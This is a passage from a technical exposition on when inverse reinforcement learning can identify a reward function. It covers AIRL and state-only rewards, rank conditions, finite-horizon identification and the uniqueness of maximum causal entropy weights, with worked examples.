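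The condition also fails if the process can start in a state but never re-enter it, because that state is linked to no other. Its reward is a fixed bonus that the agent collects before its choices have any effect. Fu and colleagues note that an ergodic environment (one where the agent can get from any state to any other and isn't locked into a periodic cycle) satisfies the condition if every state has an added action that keeps the agent there, because each state is then linked to all the states it leads to.

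It is less clear how often the condition holds in practice. Fu and colleagues state that all their experimental environments satisfy it. *f-IRL* (2020), which presents a method for inferring state-only rewards, calls the condition mild and states that all its own environments satisfy it too. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether it holds in standard benchmarks such as Atari games or the simulated robots of the MuJoCo physics engine.

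### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues built the state-only restriction into an algorithm, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator and, at the same time, a classifier to tell the demonstrator's transitions from the learner's. For a transition from s to s' under action a, the classifier's estimate of the probability that it came from the demonstrator is

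D(s,a,s') = exp(f(s,a,s')) / ( exp(f(s,a,s')) + π(a|s) ),

where f is a learned function and π is the learner's current policy. The learner receives the reward log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). Its expected sum is the return under f plus the entropy of the learner's choices, so the learner is solving a soft-optimal problem with f as the reward.

Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the best possible classifier outputs 1/2 for every transition. This requires exp(f) = π(a|s), so f is the log-policy reward. Kang stresses that this is no new information, because an observer could estimate the same quantity directly from the choice frequencies. The separation of reward from value comes from the form that Fu and colleagues impose on f:

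f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

Here g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs the shaping. Suppose that transitions are deterministic and the true reward is R(s), with soft value function V. Then log π(a|s) = R(s) + γV(s') − V(s). Setting this equal to f and rearranging gives

( g(s) − h(s) ) − ( R(s) − V(s) ) = γ( V(s') − h(s') ).

The left side depends only on s, so V − h has the same value at every state reachable from s in one step. If all states are linked, V − h is constant, and therefore so is g − R. The algorithm recovers the reward and the value function, each up to a constant.

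Kang's argument requires a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, a sufficiently connected transition graph that the data cover, and training that reaches the exact equilibrium. Without a state-only reward, g could become the log-policy reward while h stayed at zero. Deterministic dynamics matter because the classifier evaluates individual transitions. When an action has several possible outcomes, f can equal log π(a|s) for all of them only if h has the same value at each. The true soft value function usually differs between outcomes, so the classifier cannot reach its optimum with the true reward and value function. Fu and colleagues suggest viewing f in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage, but their proof that AIRL recovers the reward covers only deterministic environments.

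### A linked environment that hides a reward

Fu and colleagues also state a more general theorem about any method that infers a state-only reward. They do not restrict it to deterministic dynamics, but the proof infers equal values at all successor states from equal expected values, and this step fails when transitions are random.

Take three states and two actions with the same effects in every state. Action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and action b leads to them with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Every state can lead to every other, so all states are linked. The equation for each of the three states is

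λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = 0.2γ( v(1) − v(2) ).

The value of state 3 has dropped out because the agent goes there a fifth of the time whichever action it takes. All three equations are the same, so the stacked matrix has rank 1 instead of the required 2, and the consistent state-only rewards form a two-dimensional set. One dimension is the usual constant and the other is the reward in state 3.

With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and rewards of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, the log odds are 0.18 and the agent chooses action a 54.5% of the time. This probability is the same whether the reward in state 3 is 5 or −100. Suppose the environment later offered an action that led to state 3 with certainty. The agent would usually take it if the reward there were 5 and avoid it if the reward were −100, so the observer could not predict its choice.

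Cao and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues did not state precisely what the condition requires of the actions, and that on some readings it is too weak. Their simplest counterexample is an environment with random transitions between all states but only one action, so the states are linked but there are no choices to learn from.

By Cao and colleagues' corrected result, linked states are necessary and sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic or the actions are rich enough. Actions are rich enough if, from each state, at least as many of them have linearly independent transition probabilities as there are possible next states. Suppose a state has three possible successors and three such actions. If κ has the same expected value c under all three actions, then κ − c averages to zero under three independent sets of weights, so κ must equal c at all three successors. The rest of the argument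 is the same as in the deterministic case.

Linking remains necessary in every environment. All possible successors of a state belong to the same group of linked states. If there are several groups, a function that equals 1 on one group and 0 elsewhere therefore has the same expected next value under every action at a given state, so an observer cannot detect it from choices.

The three-state example fails the second requirement because it has three possible successors and only two actions. A third action with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would reveal the missing reward, even if it were available only in state 1. Choices there would reveal the value of state 3, and the rank would rise to 2. Rich actions in every state are therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the rank test is the sharper condition.

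### A replacement test that fails

In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose replacing decomposability with a different rank condition. They average the transition probabilities over the demonstrator's actions to get one matrix P, and require P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix.

The three-state example passes this test. The demonstrator chooses action a equally often in every state, so the rows of P are identical and P − I has rank 2. But the demonstrator's behavior still doesn't determine the reward in state 3. The test doesn't detect this because averaging over actions discards the comparisons between them, which are the observer's only information about values.

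The test can also reject an environment in which the policy does identify the reward. Zhang and colleagues give a chain where the agent stays forever in state 1 or state 3 once it arrives, and moves from state 2 to each of the three states with probability 1/3. All states are linked, but P − I has rank 1, and they conclude that AIRL cannot recover the reward. However, two environments with this same P can differ in whether the policy identifies the reward. In one, three actions in state 2 each lead to a different state with certainty, so the demonstrator's choices reveal every value difference, and the reward is unique up to a constant. In the other, every action in state 2 has the same random outcome, so the choices give no information about the reward.

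Even the correct rank test can give the wrong answer when the observer estimates the transition probabilities from data. In the three-state example, sampling error would make the estimated effects of the two actions slightly different in each state. The three equations would no longer be identical, the rank would almost certainly be 2, and the observer would wrongly conclude that the reward in state 3 could be recovered. Rolland and colleagues address this problem for a related matrix used to test whether demonstrators in two environments identify a reward R(s,a). They require its second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing a further rank, to exceed a threshold proportional to the error in the transition probabilities.

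### Variables that no action affects

In the three-state example, whether the agent is in state 3 is effectively a separate random event with probability 0.2 at each step. Economists call such a variable exogenous. Rolland and colleagues define an exogenous variable as a part of the state whose next value depends only on its own current value, not on the agent or the rest of the state. It may still affect everything else in the environment, as the weather affects traffic.

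Any function of an exogenous variable alone has the same expected next value under every action, so adding it to the reward does not change the agent's choices. If the variable has m possible values, at least m − 1 dimensions of the state-only reward are therefore unidentified, besides the constant. Rolland and colleagues prove more broadly that a reward R(s,a) cannot be identified up to a constant from any number of demonstrators in different environments, even if the exogenous variable behaves differently in each environment.

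Suppose a driver's state consists of a location and the weather, which the driver cannot control. The driver's behavior does not determine the payoff for the weather itself, such as how much the driver dislikes rainy days. With enough choice of routes, the observer can still learn that the driver likes tunnels more when it rains, because that preference compares two locations in the same weather. The ambiguity would matter only if the driver could influence which weather they experience, for example by moving to a drier city.

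Rolland and colleagues' experiments, which use rewards R(s,a) and several demonstrators, also show that a reward can predict behavior without being uniquely identified. One environment is a gridworld with 400 states, each combining a position with a wind direction that pushes the agent. Adding demonstrators with different wind distributions narrowed the set of possible rewards until there were four demonstrators, and adding more did not narrow it further. The recovered reward was still not unique, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a wind distribution that no demonstrator had faced.

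The other example is an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies for reasons outside its control. With two demonstrators, the test matrix had rank 552, below the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, rewards consistent with both demonstrators gave the right policy when productivity became much more volatile.

### Experiments with state-only rewards

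Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states, four actions and a reward of 1 in a single state. With a state-only reward, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant, and the recovered reward still gave an optimal policy after they changed the transition probabilities. When the reward could depend on the action, the algorithm recovered a shaped advantage function, and the policy trained on it after the change was only slightly better than random choice. Random dynamics favor identification because the three action comparisons in each of the 16 states give 48 equations for 15 unknown value differences.

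In harder tests with simulated bodies, Fu and colleagues first moved a wall in a small maze between training and testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. Methods with action-dependent rewards learned to favor the old path, which the wall now blocked. In a second task, AIRL inferred a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forward. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. With a state-only reward, this policy learned a new crawling gait and scored 130.3. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a copy of the original policy scored −58.8.

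Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) repeated the ant task in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*. Their method, ML-IRL, alternates between improving a soft-optimal policy and adjusting the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. They compared it with AIRL, f-IRL and IQ-Learn, which computes its reward from a learned soft action-value function. In the first column of the table, each algorithm inferred a reward from the healthy ant, and the disabled ant was then trained on that reward. In the second, each algorithm learned in the disabled ant's environment from the healthy ant's demonstrations.

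| Method | Reward transferred | Demonstrations transferred |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
| f-IRL, state-only | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

The state-only methods transfer much better than IQ-Learn, whose reward depends heavily on the original dynamics. The best transferred reward reaches only 59% of the score for the true reward. Limited data, imperfect training and any failure of identification can all lower these scores, so they do not show whether the dynamics satisfied the rank condition.

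### How much the assumption rules out

A state-only reward cannot include a penalty for the fuel, effort or money that an action uses. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, the firm's action is the money it spends on new capital, and its reward includes that spending. They identified the reward by instead restricting it to a weighted sum of three known features, two of which depend on the action.

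Restricting the reward to depend only on states affects imitation differently across tasks. When Fu and colleagues trained and tested AIRL in the same environment, the restriction lowered its score on a simulated running robot, Half-Cheetah, from 1,839.8 to 891.9, but barely changed its score on another robot, Swimmer, from 139.1 to 136.4. Zeng and colleagues found that the state-only version of their method scored higher on two of five robots, including Half-Cheetah, and lower on the other three. They also point out that a state-only reward can be fitted even when demonstrations record the states visited but not the actions taken.

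Identifiability also depends on how the state is defined. An analyst could try to represent action costs by including the previous action in the state, so that the reward for an action arrives one step later. The enlarged states have nk unknown values, but the available choices and their consequences still depend only on the original state, so there are only n(k − 1) independent equations. At least n dimensions remain free, as many as for an unrestricted reward R(s,a).

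A narrower class of state-only rewards can be identifiable even when the general class is not. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) treats the rewards that are weighted sums of given features as a subspace. The remaining ambiguity is the overlap between this subspace and the reward changes that preserve the policy, and it can be computed in polynomial time. The paper considers finite horizons, but the geometry is the same. In one of its gridworlds, a wall forces an agent that starts in the left column to walk up that column, so the rewards there are not identified. When the reward depended only on the distances to a burger restaurant and a charging station, the policy identified it up to a constant for every placement reported, and exactly for most of them.

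Economists usually fix the reward of one action in each state instead. Kang presents this approach, which Magnac and Thesmar introduced in 2002. If the reference action a₀ has reward zero everywhere, the general formula for the reward becomes

v(s) = γE[v(s')|s,a₀] − λ log π(a₀|s).

This equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason the soft Bellman equation does. The rest of the reward follows from v. Kang calls the assumption a normalization because, unlike the state-only assumption, it fits any policy that gives every action positive probability.

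The two assumptions can lead to different rewards from the same data. In the two-state example, setting the reward for "go to A" to zero in both states gives a payoff of 0.9 for choosing B, while the state-only assumption gives a payoff of 1 for being in B. Both rewards fit the original behavior exactly but predict different choices once the dynamics change, so the observer needs information beyond that behavior to decide whether the payoff is for being in B or for choosing it.

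## Finite horizons and rewards that do not change over time

An observer can tell a reward for being in B from a reward for choosing B if the agent's task has a known end. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, suppose the agent makes a fixed number of decisions and receives no reward after the last one. If the reward is 1 for each step that begins in B, the last decision cannot affect the reward, so the agent picks each action half the time. At every earlier decision, it chooses B with probability 0.711. If the reward is instead 0.9 for choosing B, that probability is 0.711 at every decision, including the last.

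### Equations from every time step

Let the agent make T decisions, numbered from t = 0 to t = T − 1, and then collect a terminal reward g(s) that depends on the state where it ends up. The soft Bellman equation now runs backwards from V_T = g and gives a separate policy π_t for each step. Solving it for the reward works as before:

R(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + V_t(s) − γE[V_{t+1}(s')].

If the reward may change from step to step, the extra policies don't help identify it, because n numbers remain free at each step, as in the characterization by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. A constant reward must satisfy the equation with the same left side at every t. With 100 states, five actions and ten decisions, up to 4,000 observed numbers constrain the same 500 rewards. Most time-varying policies therefore fit no constant reward, so the data can refute the assumption that the reward is constant.

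The last decision is the easiest to interpret because only the known terminal reward follows it. If the terminal reward g is zero, λ times the log odds between two actions equals the difference in their rewards. The last policy therefore determines all reward differences within each state, leaving one unknown number per state. Comparisons between states have to come from earlier decisions.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

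*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this problem for deterministic transitions. It calls a model weakly identifiable if the policy determines the return of every trajectory up to a constant for each starting state, and strongly identifiable if the policy determines the reward of every state-action pair up to a single constant.

A deterministic environment with one starting state is always weakly identifiable. To see this, multiply the log-policy equation for step t by γᵗ and add the equations along a trajectory. The intermediate values cancel, leaving

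λ Σ γᵗ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ γᵗR(s_t,a_t) + γᵀg(s_T) − V_0(s_0).

The observer can compute the left side and knows g, so only the constant V_0(s_0) hides the return. (Kim and colleagues set g to zero and do not discount the entropy bonus, but they reach the same conclusion.)

Inferring individual rewards from these returns requires enough trajectories with different combinations of state-action pairs, because each return gives only a total. For γ = 1, Kim and colleagues construct a matrix of the number of times each trajectory uses each state-action pair. The model is strongly identifiable exactly when this matrix has rank nk, the number of unknown rewards.

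They also translate the rank condition into a property of a graph. The graph has a point for every state-action pair and an arrow from (s,a) to (s',a') if action a leads from s to s'. It is coverable if, from some starting point, the agent can reach every point in exactly the same number of steps, T₀. If a strongly connected graph, one with a path from any point to any other, is coverable, the reward is identifiable at every horizon of at least 2T₀ + 1 decisions. If it isn't coverable, the reward is unidentifiable at every horizon.

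A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. Computing the greatest common divisor of the cycle lengths tests this in time proportional to the number of arrows. For other graphs, Kim and colleagues raise the transition matrix to a high power and check the starting rows for zeros. If there are none, the reward is identifiable at a long enough horizon. If there are any, the reward may or may not be identifiable.

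Cao and colleagues show why cycles matter by considering the shortest path from the start to each state. The lists of visits along these paths are linearly independent, because each path contains a state that the shorter ones lack. But the paths have different lengths and the demonstrator always makes T decisions, so loops are added at the start to make the lengths equal. If the start has loops of lengths R and R' with no common factor, their combinations produce every sufficiently large length, so T = d + RR' decisions are enough, where d is the number of steps to the farthest state. If the agent can stay at the start, d + 1 decisions are enough.

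### Periodic environments

In a periodic environment, the process visits classes of states in a fixed rotation. For example, a piece that must move one square up, down, left or right on a chessboard alternates between black and white squares. Adding c to the reward on black squares and subtracting c/γ on white squares doesn't affect its choices. The two changes cancel over consecutive steps after discounting, and if the task ends between them, the leftover amount is the same for every route.

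A longer horizon cannot remove this ambiguity. The same ambiguity arises for the earlier agent that moves from a start state to L or R and then returns, because it is in the start state at every second step whichever actions it chooses.

An option to wait breaks the rotation. So if a neuroscientist wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its behavior in a maze, Kim and colleagues advise letting the mouse stay where it is. This advice assumes the mouse behaves like a soft-optimal agent and knows when the session will end.

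### Random transitions

Even weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues give an example where every action leads to every state with equal probability. If one state's reward is 10 higher than the others', trajectories through that state have higher returns. But the agent cannot make such a trajectory more likely, so it chooses actions uniformly, as it would if all rewards were equal.

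Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and an arbitrary known terminal reward, using two conditions. One is full access, which an environment has at horizon T if an agent that starts in s₀ could be in any state when it makes its last decision. They prove in Theorem 3 that the policies determine a reward R(s,a) that does not change over time, up to a constant, only if the environment has full access at some horizon. If it doesn't, the agent cannot reach some state, never returns to its starting state, or rotates periodically through the states.

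The other condition, full action rank, concerns how much the agent can vary the time it spends in each state. Each plan of action has a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state over the T decisions. The environment has full action rank if n plans have linearly independent lists, where n is the number of states. By Theorem 4, full access and full action rank at horizon T together identify the reward up to a constant. If the environment has full access but not full action rank, the reward remains ambiguous by more than a constant.

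The proof starts from the last decision. Write v(s) for the unknown soft value V_{T−1}(s). The reward is then

R(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γE[g(s')],

so finding the n values of v is enough. Inserting this expression into the equation for an earlier step gives a recursion for the values:

V_t(s) = v(s) + γE[V_{t+1}(s')|s,a] + λ log( π_{T−1}(a|s) / π_t(a|s) ) − γE[g(s')|s,a].

This equation holds for every action separately, whereas the soft Bellman equation combines all actions in a log-sum-exp. The observer can therefore follow any plan from s₀ to the end, replacing each value by the next. The result is

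V_0(s₀) = Σ_s d(s)v(s) + a number computed from the policies and g.

Each plan gives one such equation. If n plans have linearly independent lists of visits, their equations determine v once V_0(s₀) is fixed. Changing V_0(s₀) by c shifts every v(s) by the same amount (c/T when γ = 1), because every plan has the same total discounted number of visits. The reward is therefore determined up to an additive constant.

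Cao and colleagues write a plan as a list of actions, one per step. With random transitions, the action must also be able to depend on the state. A footnote in their paper covers this by treating a rule that assigns an action to every state as a single action. Otherwise the rank condition can fail in an environment where the policies identify the reward. Suppose two states are mirror images, each offering "stay" and "switch", and the agent is equally likely to enter either one first. Any fixed list of actions then gives both states the same expected number of visits, although the agent's choices between staying and switching show which state it prefers.

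Full action rank fails in the earlier example where the agent enters state 3 with probability 0.2 whatever it does. A fixed end does not help identify the reward in that example, because no plan changes the expected number of visits to state 3 after the start. If the actions are rich enough, in the same sense as for state-only rewards, the result for deterministic environments still holds, with the same bounds on T.

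### Three states and seven decisions

Cao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three states. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. It starts in A and makes seven decisions, with γ = 1. The loops A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, and both other states are one step from A, so the bound is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

Suppose, for example, that λ = 1, the terminal reward is zero, and the reward is 1 for each step that begins in C and 0 for the others. At the first decision, the agent goes to C with probability 0.627. The probability of going to C is 0.731 if the agent is in A with two decisions left, and 0.5 at the last decision. The table lists three paths, and its last column gives the sum of log(π_t/π_6) over the actions along each path, which the observer can compute from the policies.

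| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C | Observed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.398 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 | −0.602 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 | −0.909 |

For each path, multiplying each state's visit count by its value of v and adding the results gives V_0(A) plus the observed sum. The visit counts (3,2,2), (3,3,1) and (4,3,0) are linearly independent, so the three equations determine v up to an additive constant. The top two paths differ by one visit to C in place of one to B, which gives v(C) − v(B) = 1. The bottom two differ by one visit to A in place of one to C, which gives v(A) − v(C) = −0.307.

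B and C each have a single action, so their rewards equal v(B) and v(C). In A, the two actions are equally likely at the last decision, so each has reward v(A) − log 2. The rewards in A and B are therefore equal and the reward in C is 1 higher, as in the reward that generated the behavior.

This environment needs only five decisions, not seven, because the lists (3,2,0), (2,2,1) and (2,1,2) are already independent. With four, the agent can still end in any state, but the only lists are (2,2,0) and (2,1,1), so subtracting 1 from the reward in A and adding 1 in B and C leaves every return unchanged. The bound from Kim and colleagues is looser. Covering their graph for this environment takes five steps, so they guarantee identification from 11 decisions onward.

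On an infinite horizon, even a state-only reward is not identifiable in the same environment, because A is not linked to either of the other states.

### A faster test

The number of plans grows exponentially with the horizon, so checking full action rank by listing them becomes impractical. Shehab and colleagues instead treat the rewards and the soft values at every step as the unknowns of one linear system. The system has one equation for each combination of a time, a state the agent can occupy at that time, and an action. Some time-invariant reward explains the policies exactly when the system has a solution.

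Any two solutions for the same policies differ by a solution of the system with every observed log probability set to zero. The reward parts of these differences form K, the space of reward changes that the observer cannot detect. The reward is strongly identifiable if and only if K contains only constants and so has dimension 1. Computing this dimension takes polynomial time.

Shehab and colleagues add an "almost-strong" version of identifiability, between weak and strong, which requires the returns of all trajectories to be determined up to one shared constant, whatever their starting state. Suppose a process can start in state X or Y and never visits either afterwards. Adding 5 to every reward in X raises the returns of trajectories from X but not from Y. Weak identifiability permits this ambiguity, but almost-strong identifiability does not. Their tests for the weak and almost-strong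 versions examine trajectories one at a time, which saves memory, but the number of trajectories can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

They applied the tests to a 5 × 5 gridworld with 15 decisions. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent moves to a random neighboring cell or stays where it is. The reward was strongly identifiable from every starting cell. It was no longer strongly identifiable when they changed the gridworld so that the agent could not stay in place, because if the cells are colored like a chessboard, every move then took the agent to a cell of the other color.

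In another version, the agent could leave a strip of cells but not enter it. An agent that started inside the strip did not reveal the rewards there.

### A known end and a known terminal reward

All these results depend on knowing the terminal reward. For any function δ of the state, adding δ(s) to the terminal reward and δ(s) − γE[δ(s')] to the reward at every step raises every soft value by δ(s) and leaves the policy unchanged at every step. An observer who doesn't know the terminal reward is therefore left with the same n free numbers as on an infinite horizon. In the two-state example, a terminal reward of 1 for ending in B would make the agent rewarded for being in B choose B with probability 0.711 at the last decision too, so it would behave exactly like the agent rewarded for choosing B.

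A zero terminal reward is plausible in a game or laboratory experiment where points stop counting after a fixed round. It is less plausible for a worker near retirement, whose savings and health keep their value afterwards.

Economists face this problem with short panels, which are data that end before the agent's horizon does. The value of continuing after the last observation then acts as an unknown terminal reward. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) find that the resulting ambiguity is comparable in size to the state space. One of their remedies is to assume that payoffs are stable over time. If the transition probabilities are also stable and the observer assumes nothing about the period after the data end, this assumption alone cannot rule out the changes by δ. The observer also needs, for example, a known payoff for one action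 in each state. Arcidiacono and Miller (2019) note in *Nonstationary dynamic models with finite dependence* that estimating models that change over time typically requires assumptions about periods far beyond the end of the data.

The demonstrator must also know when the task will end. If the task instead stops with the same probability after every step, that probability acts like additional discounting, so the policy is the same at every step and the extra equations disappear.

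Finally, the observer needs the policy at every time step and in every state the agent can occupy at that step. Cao and colleagues point out that learning this policy requires many separate episodes, whereas a single long trajectory can reveal a stationary policy. An experimenter can have the same player repeat a short game many times, but each worker has only one career, so an economist studying careers has to pool workers and assume that they share a reward.

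Small errors in the estimated policies can also make a constant reward appear to change, or hide a real change. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds, among the rewards that fit the policies, one that changes the fewest times. When the policies are estimated, the method allows for sampling error. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with 50 decisions and five changes in the reward, the algorithm found all five changes from the exact policies and from policies estimated with 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000.

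## Uniqueness of maximum causal entropy solutions for linear rewards

If the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(s,a) of d known features, such as travel time, tolls and left turns, the observer needs to find only d weights instead of the nk entries of a reward table. Maximum causal entropy IRL is a common way to estimate these weights. The fitted policy is unique whenever some policy matches the demonstrator's features, but the weights may not be unique, and finite weights may not exist. Accounts of the method often conflate these three questions.

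### From matched features to reward weights

Ziebart and colleagues did not start from a reward. They looked for a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's feature expectations and, among all such policies, chose the one with the highest causal entropy. Write f(π) for the discounted feature expectations of a policy, H(π) for its discounted causal entropy and f_D for the demonstrator's feature expectations. The problem is then

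maximize λH(π) over all policies π, subject to f(π) = f_D.

The factor λ does not change the solution, but it sets the units of the weights. The original formulation has λ = 1.

In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent starts in A and the single feature equals 1 in B. A demonstrator who chooses B with probability 0.711 at each step has a feature expectation of 9 × 0.711 = 6.40. An agent that leaves A with probability 0.197 at each step and then stays in B forever has the same feature expectation. The demonstrator's policy has the most causal entropy of all policies with this feature expectation.

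The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to charge a price θᵢ for each unit of mismatch in feature i. This gives the Lagrangian

L(π,θ) = λH(π) + θ·(f(π) − f_D).

The term θ·f(π) is the expected return of π under the reward θ·φ(s,a). For fixed θ, the best policy is therefore the soft-optimal policy π_θ for that reward, and the prices are reward weights. Let J(θ) be the maximum of θ·f(π) + λH(π), which is the soft value of the start. The dual problem is to choose the weights that minimize

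g(θ) = J(θ) − θ·f_D.

For each policy, L is a linear function of θ. The dual loss g is the largest of these linear functions at every θ, so it is convex. Its gradient is the mismatch in feature expectations,

∇g(θ) = f(π_θ) − f_D,

because a small change in θ affects L directly through this mismatch, while readjusting the policy adds only a much smaller gain. Gradient descent raises the weight of a feature when the demonstrator collects more of it than the current policy does, then solves for the new soft-optimal policy and repeats. In the example with λ = 1, J(θ) = 10 log(1 + e^(0.9θ)). The gradient is 9p − 6.40, where p is the probability of choosing B under π_θ, and it reaches zero at θ = 1.

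Gleave and Toyer point out that the constrained problem is not convex in the action probabilities. The chance of reaching a later state depends on products of these probabilities, so feature expectations are not linear in them. The problem becomes convex if the unknowns are instead the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state, because feature expectations are linear in these numbers and causal entropy is concave in them. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, proved that strong duality holds, meaning that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same change of variables to obtain a convex dual for agents in very large populations.

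### Why the policy is unique

Suppose two different policies both matched f_D with the highest possible entropy. The average of their expected visits to each state-action pair would also match f_D, because the constraint is linear. This average would have strictly higher entropy than either policy, because mixing two different action distributions in a state that both policies visit adds randomness. This contradicts the assumption, so the two policies must agree in every state that they visit.

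The fitted policy can differ from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator in the example were the agent that rarely leaves A but never leaves B, the method would still return the policy that chooses B with probability 0.711 everywhere, because the single feature doesn't distinguish between the two policies.

### Which changes to the weights leave the policy alone

Let ξ be a change to the weights, so that the reward changes by ξ·φ(s,a). The data leave the direction ξ undetermined exactly when this change is averaged potential shaping wherever the demonstrator goes, that is, when some function ψ of the state satisfies

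ξ·φ(s,a) = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s')] on all visited pairs.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connect this criterion to the curvature of the dual loss. The Hessian H(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives of g, and its kernel is the set of directions in which the curvature is zero. They work with a finite horizon and no discounting. With discounting, their formula becomes

ξᵀH(θ)ξ = (1/λ) E[ Σ γᵗ A_ξ(sₜ,aₜ)² ],

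where the expectation follows π_θ and A_ξ(s,a) is the advantage of an action when ξ·φ is the whole reward and there is no entropy bonus. The sum is zero only if ξ·φ gives no action an advantage on any visited pair. That is the case exactly when ξ·φ is potential shaping there, so the kernel of the Hessian is the set of unidentified directions.

The kernel of the dual loss's Hessian is the same at every θ, because all soft-optimal policies in an environment visit the same state-action pairs and a shaping term gives no action an advantage under any policy. If the Hessian has full rank at one θ, it therefore has full rank everywhere, and the dual loss has at most one minimum. An analyst can test the features before collecting demonstrations by computing the Hessian at θ = 0, where the soft-optimal policy is uniformly random.

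### A redundant feature

Add a second feature to the two-state example, equal to 1 whenever the agent chooses "go to B". Neither feature is a multiple of the other. An agent can be in B and leave, or be in A and choose B. Yet with ψ(A) = 0 and ψ(B) = 1,

φ₁(s,a) − 0.9φ₂(s,a) = ψ(s) − 0.9E[ψ(s')],

so the direction ξ = (1, −0.9) is potential shaping. With λ = 1, the log odds of choosing B are 0.9θ₁ + θ₂, and the observed log odds of 0.9 fix only this sum. The weights (1, 0), (0, 0.9), (2, −0.9) and (−9, 9) all give the same policy.

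The Hessian confirms this. It equals 10p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (0.81, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), which maps (1, −0.9) to zero. The factor 10p(1 − p) is 2.5 at θ = 0 and 2.06 at the observed policy, but the kernel does not change. The redundancy also appears in the attainable feature expectations. For an agent that starts in A, they all lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (9, 10), because every policy has the same expected total of φ₁ − 0.9φ₂.

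The weights are identifiable only if no nonzero combination of the features is potential shaping, so linear independence is not enough. A feature that is constant everywhere violates this condition, as does one that is nonzero only in states the demonstrator cannot reach.

### Claims that the weights are unique

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that matching features with the trajectory-level law "leads to a unique reward parameter solution" and so resolves reward ambiguity. Their proof shows that the solution is an exponential-form distribution, which makes the distribution unique but not the weights. The redundant feature is a counterexample within their model, which allows state and action features together. Under their formulas, the discounted total of φ₁ equals 0.9 times that of φ₂ on every trajectory that starts in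 A, so moving the weights along (1, −0.9) doesn't change any trajectory's probability.

Maximum entropy breaks ties between policies that match the same features, although Gleave and Toyer introduce it as a way to break ties between reward functions. Reward weights that produce the same soft-optimal policy also give the same entropy, so entropy can't be used to choose between them. Rolland and colleagues list maximum causal entropy among several heuristics for selecting one reward, none of which guarantees finding the true one.

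Zeng and colleagues give a correct version, which adds the assumption that the observer already knows the reward of one reference action in every state. The weights are then unique. Their argument also requires linearly independent features, because if one feature appeared twice, its weight could be split between the copies in any proportion. In the example, knowing that "go to A" has reward 1 in state B fixes θ₁ = 1 and therefore θ₂ = 0.

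A second demonstrator can also help identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a rank test for two soft-optimal demonstrators who share a linear reward but act in different environments. A direction stays unidentified only if it is potential shaping in both environments. If the second environment matched the first except that "go to B" left an agent in A where it was, φ₁ − 0.9φ₂ would no longer be shaping there, because it would penalize one of two actions with the same consequences. The two policies together would then identify both weights.

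### When no finite weights fit

Now suppose that the demonstrator in the version with one feature always goes to B. The feature expectation is 9, the highest attainable, and the dual loss is

g(θ) = 10 log(1 + e^(0.9θ)) − 9θ = 10 log(1 + e^(−0.9θ)).

It is 3.41 at θ = 1 and 0.001 at θ = 10, and it keeps falling as θ grows but never reaches zero. No finite weight minimizes it, because a soft-optimal agent with a finite reward sometimes goes to A. The constrained problem still has a solution, the policy that always goes to B, and π_θ approaches that policy as θ grows.

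The general condition follows from a bound on J. With k actions, the discounted causal entropy lies between 0 and log k/(1 − γ), so g(θ) is always within λ log k/(1 − γ) of

max over π of θ·(f(π) − f_D).

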